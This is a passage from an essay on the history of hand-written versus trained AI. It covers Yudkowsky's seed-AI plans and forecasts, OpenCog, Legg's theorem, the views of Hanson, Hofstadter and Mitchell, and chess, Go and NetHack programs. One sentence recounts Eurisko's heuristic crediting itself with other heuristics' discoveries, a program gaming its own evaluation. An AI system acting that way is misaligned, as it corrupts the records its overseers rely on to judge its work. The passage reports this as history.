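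Seed AI therefore does little to answer the labour claim. People would still have to write a working general intelligence, however weak, before it could help them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that a seed AI could not bootstrap itself from an unintelligent core. The plan would save labour only in turning a weak general intelligence into a strong one. Eurisko is only weak evidence that even this step would work, because Lenat had to keep correcting the program and it eventually stalled. The Singularity Institute never released a program that reached the first of Yudkowsky's milestones.

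### Yudkowsky's dates and disavowals

Some of Yudkowsky's early dates were forecasts, while others were targets or hopes. He feared that someone would use nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, to destroy humanity, and wanted a seed AI to arrive first. *The Plan to Singularity* set its target with this race in mind. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave a timeline he hoped for, in which the institute would borrow the world's spare computing power for a day.

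| Written | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | A seed AI surpasses people in 2020 | His "most realistic" estimate |
| 1999 | The institute tests a self-understanding AI in July 2007 | Hope |
| 1999–2000 | People finish a seed AI by 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| 2001 | The institute's final AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Forecast |

The 2001 forecast was earlier partly because he had changed his mind about who would do the work. His original plan relied on volunteers and a new AI industry, because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. After improving his theory, he decided a small private team might be enough. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), he wrote that he no longer pictured a seed AI as the culmination of all humanity's programming.

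*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) counts the 2001 forecast as a clear failure and cites it as evidence that Yudkowsky overrated his own insights into AI. Garfinkel acknowledges that he selected bad forecasts and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky had called the forecast "only a guess" that depended on funding. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he later disowned his work from 2002 as well.

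Yudkowsky's disowned forecast remains part of his record, but it matters whether he learned from the mistake. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky describes his early errors, he mainly discusses his failure to see how hard it would be to make AI safe. He says less about why he thought a few people could write a general intelligence. He still held a version of that view around 2005, when he wrote that a deeper theory would let the project succeed with fewer people, who would "have to be brilliant".

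### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

*Levels of Organization* later appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection that Ben Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin. After his company Webmind closed in 2001, Goertzel, a mathematician, started another to develop his own AI system, Novamente. In 2008 he and his colleagues turned part of that work into OpenCog, an open-source project.

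Goertzel thought that no single method would produce general intelligence, so he designed several to work on one shared store of knowledge. The store, called the AtomSpace, is a network whose nodes and links represent things such as concepts, events and procedures. A link can carry two numbers, one for how strongly it holds and another for how much evidence supports it. The main methods were:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks, which draw uncertain conclusions from existing links.
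- MOSES, which breeds small programs, keeping and varying those that do a task best.
- An attention system, which gives each item a limited budget of importance, rather like money, to decide what the other methods should work on.

For example, suppose that 80 per cent of cups are ceramic and 90 per cent of ceramic things break when someone drops them. Suppose also that 10 per cent of all the things the system knows about are ceramic, and that 20 per cent of all of them break. The system could estimate how many cups break as follows:

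- Ceramic cups contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
- Among things that are not ceramic, (0.2 − 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.9, or about 12 per cent, break. The other cups therefore contribute 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.02.
- The total is about 74 per cent.

The calculation assumes that cups break as often as other things made of similar materials, but a steel cup might be an exception. The formula also doesn't determine which of millions of links the system should combine, a choice that Turing thought separated brilliant reasoners from mediocre ones. Goertzel hoped for "cognitive synergy", in which one method helps another when it gets stuck. If logical reasoning had too many possibilities to search, for instance, MOSES might find a pattern that narrowed them down.

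OpenCog's developers wrote methods of reasoning and learning, and expected the system to acquire most of its knowledge itself. The project's results were modest. Novamente's best-known demonstration was a virtual dog that learned tricks, such as fetching, through imitation and reward. Later researchers used OpenCog in robots and to analyze biological data, but the combined methods never produced broad competence.

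In a 2006 talk, Goertzel argued that the Singularity could arrive in ten years "if we really, really try". A roadmap OpenCog published in the early 2010s placed full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021. Both dates passed. In 2024 he said human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. The first forecast depended on a large effort that never took place. Goertzel could fairly say that his projects had only a tiny fraction of the money that large companies later spent on trained models. But those companies spent more because smaller trained models had already worked and larger ones kept improving. OpenCog had no comparable series of results to show investors.

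Around 2020 the OpenCog team began rewriting the system as Hyperon, with much of the support from SingularityNET, a company Goertzel had co-founded. Hyperon has a new programming language, MeTTa, in which programs are patterns to match and replace. A short MeTTa program could contain the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's, together with a rule that if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z. Running the program yields the fact that Ann is Cara's grandparent. The AtomSpace stores the rule in the same form as the facts, so another MeTTa program can find the rule and rewrite it. A seed AI needs this ability, but it also needs a way to identify which rewrites are improvements, which no programming language can provide.

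The team released an early version in 2024. In 2025 it was still working to make MeTTa run faster and to move the older reasoning methods to the new system. Hyperon's design also allows for trained language models as components, since Goertzel regards them as useful but not enough for AGI by themselves. Hyperon has not shown breadth comparable to the leading trained models of 2026.

### Legg's theorem

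Shane Legg worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and in 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), he proved a limit on what a simple program can learn to predict. He measured the complexity (K) of a sequence or program as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. For any predictor p, one can build a sequence s that it never learns:

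1. Ask p for its first guess, and write down the opposite.
2. Show p what is written so far, ask for its next guess, and write down the opposite again.
3. Repeat this forever. Every guess p makes is wrong.
4. A program that prints s needs only a copy of p and a short loop that reverses its guesses. If the loop takes c bits, then K(s) ≤ K(p) + c.
5. Now suppose p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It can't learn s, so K(s) must be greater than n. Therefore K(p) > n − c.

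A predictor that starts by guessing 0, and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, gets every digit of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong. Any person would spot the pattern, and a programmer could easily add a rule for it, but another sequence would defeat the improved predictor. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than n can learn every sequence up to complexity n, so his limit is close to exact.

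This means that nobody can hand-write a short, elegant core that learns to predict everything. If the core is a million bits long and the loop adds a thousand, the core will wrongly predict every step of some sequence whose complexity is 1,001,000 bits or less.

A program also cannot get around the limit just by rewriting itself. If it receives no outside information, including random numbers, anyone can recreate its billionth version by running the original and stopping after a billion rewrites. The original, a short instruction and the number one billion, which fits in 30 bits, are therefore enough to specify that version. It may be far faster or better organized, but by Legg's measure it is hardly more complex than the original.

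A program that learns from the world, however, becomes more complex as it stores information, so a fairly short training procedure can produce a model with billions of parameters. The theorem is not a reason to prefer training to hand-coding, because it still applies to the trained model.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a small core growing into an AGI. The sequence that defeats a predictor is made by running a copy of that predictor and reversing its answers, and such sequences seldom come up in ordinary life. Some sequences would presumably defeat people too. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pointed out that a person's genetic information takes less than a gigabyte to store. Whatever brains need beyond that must come from development and experience.

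### Whether a readable mind was ever an option

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that engineers grow today's AI systems without understanding them. Yudkowsky often calls these systems "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers and programmers discussing AI safety online disagreed about whether anyone could have built a capable AI that people understood.

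Those who thought AGI could be written by hand pointed out that the plan had always been to write a learning system, not to type in facts such as "tires are black". Programmers would know the format of its beliefs, how it updated them and how it chose actions, and they would state its goals explicitly. The system might learn a billion facts that nobody had time to read, but people would understand what it did with them. Some thought it would be enough to be able to read the goals.

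They also compared the problem to computer security. Programmers can often prove that software is secure if they wrote it with proof in mind, but proving anything about an arbitrary program is much harder, and even tiny programs can be difficult. One such program starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that they all do. They concluded that designers should use only methods that never produce parts whose behavior is this hard to prove.

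Their opponents replied that intelligence has to process images, sounds and other large collections of numbers, weigh many weak pieces of evidence, and produce probabilities. They expected any program that did this well to end up resembling a giant matrix. They added that GPT-3's training procedure was already short and readable, but nobody could tell from reading it what the finished model would do. The researcher John Wentworth had argued in 2022 that systems built on logic or probability are no easier to interpret than neural networks, because the readable names on their parts may not describe what the parts do. McDermott had made a similar complaint about programs with a loop called UNDERSTAND.

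Legg's theorem, which some also cited as a reason the readable approach had failed, supports only part of that conclusion. A powerful predictor must be complex, but a complex system can still be readable. A person trained in Cyc's language, for example, can read any one of its statements, though it is harder to foresee what millions of them will do together. Legg also proved that beyond some level of complexity, a fixed system of logic cannot prove that a predictor is as powerful as it is. That does not rule out proving other things about the predictor, such as that it will keep its goals when it rewrites itself.

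Eurisko offers some evidence for both sides. Because Lenat could read its heuristics, he caught the one that was crediting itself with others' discoveries. But he caught it only afterwards, and Eurisko was far simpler than an AGI would be. Yudkowsky's early plan would have kept the program readable only for a time, because the seed AI was to rewrite itself in its own machine code. He wanted its goal system to be structurally complete before then, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was his attempt to design one. The plan's safety would have depended on that design, since people might no longer have been able to read the rewritten program.

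One participant argued that if unreadable systems would probably kill everyone and logical systems would not, people should agree to use logical systems even if they worked less well, whether or not unreadable systems had been inevitable. An opponent answered that rule-based systems had fallen behind in the 1990s and showed no sign of ever working, even with decades more effort, so the real alternative to unreadable systems was a worldwide halt. The history of expert systems and Cyc supports the opponent if "logical systems" means hand-written rules. It is weaker evidence against a readable system that learns, because few people have tried to build one on a large scale. But nobody has yet shown that such a system could match trained models while remaining readable.

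## Hanson and Hofstadter against the singularitarians

Kurzweil expected researchers to copy the design of a mind from the brain rather than invent one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that the computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for about a century, and that brain scanners were gaining precision at a similar pace. He predicted that cheap hardware would match the brain's power and that scans would show researchers how its regions work, so that they could use the same methods in software. He estimated that imitating a brain's functions takes about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected a computer to pass a demanding version of Turing's test by 2029. He thought that by 2045 machine intelligence would exceed all human intelligence by enough to transform human life irreversibly.

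The hardware part of this argument can tolerate large errors. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade, so Kurzweil could be wrong about the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand and have to move his date by only ten years. The software part is weaker, because seeing the brain in more detail does not show how long it will take to understand it.

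Many of Kurzweil's doubters had built programs by hand and knew how slowly such programs improved. Kurzweil could accept everything they reported and still keep his predicted dates, so the two sides often failed to address each other's arguments. Trained networks later benefited enormously from cheap computing, but their builders learned little from brain scans. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that today's networks have diverged considerably from their original inspiration in neuroscience.

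### Content against architecture

Robin Hanson worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, before he became an economist. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, debated whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

Hanson thought a mind's ability comes mostly from content, meaning the many facts, skills and special methods it has accumulated, and much less from the architecture that holds them together. If so, no single insight about architecture could make a weak program powerful, because the program would still lack the content. He thought Lenat had drawn the right lesson from Eurisko, and he admired Cyc. He also expected AI projects to copy and buy useful pieces from one another, which would keep any one project from getting far ahead.

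Yudkowsky replied that human brains are three or four times as large as chimpanzees' but have much the same parts. Evolution had only a few million years to produce the difference, too little time to add a vast store of content, yet only people build spacecraft. He concluded that a modest change in architecture can let a mind gather content far faster. He also distrusted forecasts based on past growth, because the people who produced that growth could not redesign their own brains, whereas a seed AI could redesign itself. Hanson answered that people's great advantage over chimpanzees was their ability to copy one another's discoveries. On that view, whole societies built up the content, and a lone program in a laboratory would not automatically share the advantage.

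Hanson thought engineers would probably scan and simulate particular human brains before anyone built human-level AI in other ways, and that the economy might then double every month or so instead of every fifteen years.

Trained models support part of each position. They need an immense amount of content, as Hanson said, but they acquire it through a fairly short learning procedure, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. However, the procedure became powerful through years of spending on data and hardware by several competing companies, not through one small team's insight. It is still unclear whether an AI that improves itself would get far ahead of its rivals.

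### Asking how far the field has come

In 2012 Hanson returned to a conference on probability in AI and assessed progress over the previous two decades. He was most impressed by a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of its 2,247 descriptions as true, and 7.9 per cent as about something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his own area had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human ability in those twenty years, and that progress had not noticeably accelerated.

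He then put the same question to other experts he met at conferences and talks. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which the research group kept updating, lists 14 numerical answers, nine of them between 5 and 10 per cent. Mitchell said 5 per cent for analogical reasoning. Shanahan, who had worked on the frame problem, said 10 per cent for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie said 20 per cent for language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1 per cent for robotic grasping. Two people said that programs that solve problems with many constraints had overtaken humans long before.

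If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in twenty years and continues at the same speed, the years remaining are

20/f − 20

which gives 180 years for an answer of 10 per cent and 380 years for 5 per cent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* ("human-level AI") sets these answers beside a larger survey from 2016, in which machine-learning researchers estimated the progress in their subfields since they had started work. The group extrapolated every answer in the same way:

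| Who answered | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts (about 15) | 372 | 2392 |
| All usable answers in 2016 (107) | 36 | 2056 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield (8) | 142 | 2162 |
| At least 10 years (38) | 86 | 2106 |
| Less than 10 years (69) | 24 | 2044 |

Mitchell's answer in 2012 leads to exactly the median date for Hanson's group, since 2012 + 380 = 2392.

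Experience explains part of the tenfold gap, because Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in a field. If most of the progress was recent, veterans averaged it with many slow years that newcomers never saw. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, lists other possible reasons, including that Hanson asked in conversation and got answers that agreed with his own.

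A more basic difficulty is that the formula assumes constant speed. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in its first twenty years:

| Progress in each later twenty-year period | Further years needed |
|---|---|
| The same as in the period before | 380 |
| Twice as much | 66 |
| Four times as much | 39 |
| Ten times as much | 22 |

An expert could honestly answer 5 per cent in any of these worlds. Hanson did ask about acceleration. Of the nine people whose answers AI Impacts recorded, four saw acceleration, three saw steady progress and two saw a slowdown. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent saw acceleration. But Grace points out that researchers may not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration.

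There was good reason to expect faster progress, because the computing power available for AI had grown roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before 2012. If human-level AI were still 372 years away and computing power kept growing at that rate, it would take about 1,000^18.6, or 10⁵⁶, times as much computing power as researchers had in 2012. That is vastly more than any plausible estimate of what evolution needed to produce people. Each thousandfold increase probably produces more progress than the last. Hanson himself has suggested that better algorithms mostly follow better hardware, which weakens the objection that the field lacked ideas rather than computing power.

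Hanson sensibly asked about fields as researchers had defined them twenty years earlier, so that nobody could count only the areas that had since done well. But his extrapolation assumes that each field advances separately. Language models improved at translation, summarizing and answering questions together, because one training procedure served for all three. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20 per cent for language implies human-level performance in 2093. Language processing has since advanced far faster than that, though robotic grasping has not made a comparable leap.

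### How Copycat solved a letter puzzle

Mitchell began working on analogy as a doctoral student of Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter thinks analogy is at the core of thought. In the 1980s he and Mitchell built Copycat, a program for solving puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *xyz* change to?"

Copycat had no fixed order of steps. Many small codelets, a word Yudkowsky later borrowed for his seed AI, competed to run, and the program chose among them partly at random. One route to an answer went like this:

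1. Codelets found that both *abc* and *xyz* run forwards through the alphabet, and matched *a* with *x* and *c* with *z*.
2. Others described the change as "replace the rightmost letter with its successor".
3. The program tried this on *xyz* and got stuck, because it had no letter after *z*.
4. It raised its "temperature", a number that made its choices more random, and broke up some of the matches.
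5. A codelet found that *a* is the first letter of the alphabet and *z* is the last. This made the concept "opposite" more active, and the program now matched *a* with *z*.
6. To fit the new match, "rightmost" became "leftmost" and "successor" became "predecessor". The program replaced *x* with *w* and answered *wyz*.

Copycat gave the duller answer *xyd* more often than *wyz*, but *wyz* is a neat solution that many people miss, and it was not written anywhere in the program. Copycat also dealt with relevance in a way that Dreyfus thought programs could not, since what it had found so far affected which features it looked for next.

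But Hofstadter and Mitchell had written all of Copycat's knowledge themselves: the alphabet, a small network of concepts, the strength of the links between them and every kind of codelet. One person can list everything in a 26-letter alphabet, just as one person can list everything on SHRDLU's table. Hofstadter's students built related programs for other small subjects, such as number puzzles and the design of typefaces, but none of them grew to cover ordinary life.

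### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter always thought machine intelligence was possible in principle, because a brain is a physical object that a computer could simulate. For that reason he regarded Dreyfus as an opponent. But he doubted it would come soon, since decades of work on small programs had given him little reason to expect rapid progress. At the Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, he complained that few scientists had bothered to examine Kurzweil's claims. He thought Kurzweil mixed sound ideas with wild ones, and he doubted the timetable, but he would not rule out the scenario.

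By then two programs had shaken Hofstadter. He had speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. The other was EMI, which the composer David Cope used to recombine fragments of a composer's scores into new pieces. When Hofstadter had a pianist play one real and one imitation Chopin mazurka at a leading American music school, many of the teachers took EMI's piece for the real one. Mitchell describes this in a 2019 book, in a passage that commenters reproduce under the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*. She also recalls him telling Google engineers in 2014 that he was "terrified", though still very sceptical of Kurzweil's Singularity. Neither program learned the way modern networks do. Hofstadter was first frightened because narrow programs,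 largely written by hand, could do things he had thought required a whole mind.

Hofstadter publicly reversed his position in a 2023 interview, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* excerpts at length. He recalled expecting machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind, but he now thought they might soon be far more intelligent than people. He was torn between thinking this would take five years, thinking it would take twenty, and having no idea. He found the prospect terrifying and said he thought about it every day.

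Hofstadter was also surprised by how the new models work. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had made "strange loops", in which a system represents itself, central to having a self. In a language model, signals pass through the network in only one direction, and he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that. The model does have a kind of loop, since it reads back each word it has written before producing the next. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, does not count this as self-reference. Like many readers, Aaronson took from Hofstadter's book the idea that self-reference would be the secret of AI. But he argues that today's models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem better than most people can, even though nobody had to build self-reference into them. If he is right, programmers did not have to write this part of a mind by hand.

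Hofstadter's change of mind is good evidence that he had based his estimate of "hundreds of years" on the difficulty of the methods he knew. It is weaker evidence about how soon machines will surpass people, since he said his new dates were guesses.

Hofstadter has not become an AI enthusiast. In May 2026 he published a paper, "Is there an 'I' in AI?", which the blogger kwnorton quotes in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. The blogger wrote the post with an AI's help, so the quotations may not be accurate. According to the post, Hofstadter argues that words have meaning when they behave like the things they stand for, and that language models' words already do so to a limited degree. One model's advice on stacking a book, a laptop, nine eggs, a bottle and a nail was sensible except for the claim that the nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling off. Such blunders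 make him doubt again that the models have concepts, and he finds the doubt a relief. Even so, he suspects that a machine with a real "I" could exist as early as 2033.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell drew different conclusions from much the same experience. Her *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes four mistakes that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon.

One fallacy Mitchell describes is to treat any success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus had called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Bar-Hillel, and his brother Stuart compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell's examples include claims about Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue fits her argument well, because it led to little outside chess. GPT-3 fits much less well, since larger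 models of the same general kind went on to converse, write programs and prove theorems. The fallacy is real, but people could not tell from a first success alone whether it would lead to more general abilities.

People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that this is often wrong because perception and movement were refined over a very long period of evolution, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are. This explains much of the history of hand-coding, in which programs proved theorems before they could recognize a cup. But Mitchell's list of the hardest things for machines included carrying on a conversation, which they were doing fluently within two years.

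Her third fallacy extends McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics from programs to tests. A test with "reading comprehension" in its name may measure something much narrower. In the Quanta interview, she describes an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams well. Researchers then found that it could also answer them well without the diagrams, because something in the wording of the questions gave away the answers.

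The last fallacy is to believe that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Mitchell has become more cautious on this point. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, reports that she calls herself "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks having one makes learning more efficient. She also said that language models did not yet have the world models or the capacity for analogy that people use to deal with novelty.

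Copycat's puzzles are one way to examine that claim. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as students on letter-string analogies. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then tried such puzzles with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse, which suggests that they had relied on familiarity with the usual alphabet. Webb's group replied that the models were bad at counting along an unfamiliar list, and showed that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run a program to do the counting. Both findings can be true, and people can still disagree about whether counting is part of the analogy or a separate skill.

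By July 2026 Mitchell was as surprised as Hofstadter by what training on huge amounts of text and images had achieved. "I never would've dreamed it," she told Quanta Magazine. She added that early researchers had tried to program human psychology into machines, which had not succeeded the way learning from data has. But she objects to inferring too much from tests. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training as radiologists, and ten years later there is a shortage of them. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's many tasks, and she thinks it is a fallacy to suppose that a program that can do the separate tasks can do the whole job.

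She was asked about an AI that had just solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős by combining two distant areas of mathematics. She considered this creative, but it reminded her of Lenat's discovery program, AM, which produced hundreds of ideas and left a person to pick out the good ones. She did not know how many wrong paths the new model had followed, or how it had recognized the right one. However, mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, while Lenat had no comparable test for whether one of AM's concepts was worth having.

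## Hand-written and trained programs measured on the same tasks

Games share this advantage with proofs. A chess program either beats its opponent or doesn't, so people who disagree about how to build programs can at least find out whose program plays better. Sutton's essay on the "bitter lesson" is the best-known account of how contests between hand-written and trained programs tend to end.

### Sutton's claim

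Sutton's main lesson from seven decades of AI research, in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), is that general methods that use computing power are "ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin. The two methods he meant are search, which tries out possibilities, and learning. He attributed their advantage mostly to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Researchers plan as though their computing power will stay fixed, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

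He based the lesson on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation through search and learning.

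Sutton thought the two approaches need not conflict but usually do, because researchers have limited time and because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computing power harder to use.

People can write a search procedure entirely by hand, so the success of search is not always evidence against hand-coding. Sutton counts Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as a success for search, although Deep Blue was largely hand-coded. His third observation challenges hand-coding most directly.

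His history is also a little too simple. He describes a 1970s DARPA speech recognition competition as a win for statistical methods over human knowledge of words and sounds. Harpy, the program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, combined the two. It searched a large network of possible sounds, using pronunciations and a grammar that people had supplied. Statistical methods came to dominate the field later.

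### Chess

Deep Blue, which fulfilled Simon's 1957 forecast thirty years late, scored a position by adding up the values of its features. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, put the number of features at about 8,000. To score the rooks, for example, the chip checked each column of the board for enemy pawns, for anything blocking the way and for how close the column was to the centre, then looked up the value of that combination in a table. A rook behind one of its own pawns got about half the usual value if the pawn might soon capture an enemy pawn and clear the way. This rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

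An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team decided that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation, adding some 1,600 features. This complicates Sutton's view that the victory came from massive search. But the team also increased the number of chess chips from 216 to 480, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Campbell and colleagues call both the search and the evaluation critical. They also report that some of the hand-chosen values for the pawns sheltering a king were systematically too low when checked with an automatic tool.

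Later programs such as Stockfish, which volunteers develop, kept the same basic design. In 2017 DeepMind replaced the hand-written evaluation with a trained network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how their program, AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself, starting with random parameters and the rules of the game:

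1. The network takes a position and produces a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. The program searches ahead, concentrating on moves that the network favours and that it has not yet tried often. The amount of search each move receives gives a better set of probabilities, π.
3. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z.
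4. It adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong prediction. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second penalizes the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search preferred, and the third discourages very large parameters. The search improves the network, which then improves the search.

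AlphaZero beat the 2016 version of Stockfish in a match of 100 games, winning 28 and drawing 72. Each program had a fixed minute per move, an unusual time limit that nobody had tuned Stockfish for. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a fairer match of 1,000 games, with three hours for each game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but won because it was much better at judging which positions mattered. The result only partly fits Sutton's lesson, because learning won but more search did not.

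Chess players measure differences in strength in Elo points. A player who is d points stronger should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, counting a draw as half. A lead of 100 points means a score of 64 per cent. AlphaZero's 57 per cent in the longer match corresponds to a lead of about 52.

Stockfish's developers were still improving its hand-written evaluation when they replaced it with something better. Version 11, released in January 2020, still used hand-written evaluation, and the developers put it 150 points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Some of the gain came from better search, and ratings from different conditions don't prove that version 11 would have beaten AlphaZero. But the program made that gain in two years, so Sutton's third observation does not describe chess well.

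They found it in a small network designed to run fast on ordinary processors and first used for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes how the developers trained it to predict the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. At first, that search relied on the hand-written evaluation that the network later replaced.

| Comparison | Difference in Elo points |
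|---|---|
| Network against hand-written evaluation, August 2020 | about +90 |
| Adding the hand-written evaluation back for lopsided positions, August 2020 | +20 |
| Stockfish 12 against Stockfish 11, September 2020 | about +130 |
| Removing the hand-written evaluation completely, 2023 | about −2 |
| Stockfish 16 with its network against the same version without it, 2025 test | +295 |

The second row comes from *Stockfish NNUE* and the third from Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. For about three years from August 2020, Stockfish combined hand-written evaluation with a trained network, as defenders of built-in knowledge would have hoped. But by 2023 the hand-written part added little. In Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers explain that the old code made up about a quarter of the program and that they had failed to use it to improve the network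 as they had hoped. They removed it at a loss of two points, and version 16.1 was the first release without it.

After Pohl (2025), in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE*, published the 295-point gap shown in the last row of the table, Jörg Oster objected that developers had spent three years tuning the search to suit the network. Another forum member replied that the last Stockfish built around hand-written evaluation was rated 3470 on the same list, close to the 3484 that Pohl measured for Stockfish 16 with hand-written evaluation. This suggests that the tuning had not badly weakened the old evaluation. But the developers stopped improving it in 2020, so nobody knows how good it would be after three more years of work.

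Stockfish is still partly hand-written. People wrote its search, including many rules for skipping unpromising moves, and they still choose the network's inputs. Version 19 gained strength partly from new inputs describing pairs of pawns, even though training now draws on hundreds of billions of positions. Unlike Deep Blue's developers, Stockfish's developers don't have to decide what a pair of pawns is worth.

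### Go

Go is better evidence for Sutton's view than chess is. A player has about 250 possible moves in a typical position, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly four billion sequences, compared with 810,000 in chess. Programmers also could not say what made a position good. Counting the pieces gives a rough answer in chess, but in Go a large group of stones may be worthless because the opponent can eventually capture it.

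Go programs with hand-written patterns and rules could beat beginners, so *Learning to Play* (2026) goes slightly too far when it claims that no scientist could find successful heuristics for Go. But these programs were weak against anyone better. In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur who also wrote Go programs, gave a leading program a head start of 29 stones and still won.

The first big improvement in Go programs came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a move by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. Programmers no longer had to write down what a good position looks like. Two years later, a program using this method beat a professional with a nine-stone head start. DeepMind then added trained networks to the search, and in 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one with no head start.

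AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from playing itself, but it still used one human insight. A Go position has the same value when the board is rotated or reflected, so programmers could turn each position into eight training examples. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry because it doesn't hold for chess. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The two programs differed in other ways, so the result shows that a program could win without the insight but does not prove that the insight was useless.

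### NetHack

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition open to both hand-written and trained programs, which the hand-written programs won. NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores about 50 levels of a dungeon to retrieve an amulet and escape with it. The game generates a new dungeon each time and contains hundreds of kinds of monster and object, and a player who dies must start again from the beginning.

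Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track, and a top score about five times as high. That neural entry was also mostly hand-written. Its developers trained a network to fight monsters, but wrote the rules for exploring, eating and handling equipment. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the lead over neural approaches at more than four times.

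The winner, AutoAscend, had a list of strategies, with rules for when one should interrupt another. It stopped exploring to fight a monster, and stopped fighting if it urgently needed healing. Someone who knows the game can write down its rules for food in an afternoon. It ate fresh, safe corpses where it found them, and ate stored rations when hungry. As a last resort, it prayed when fainting, but not within 500 turns of its previous prayer.

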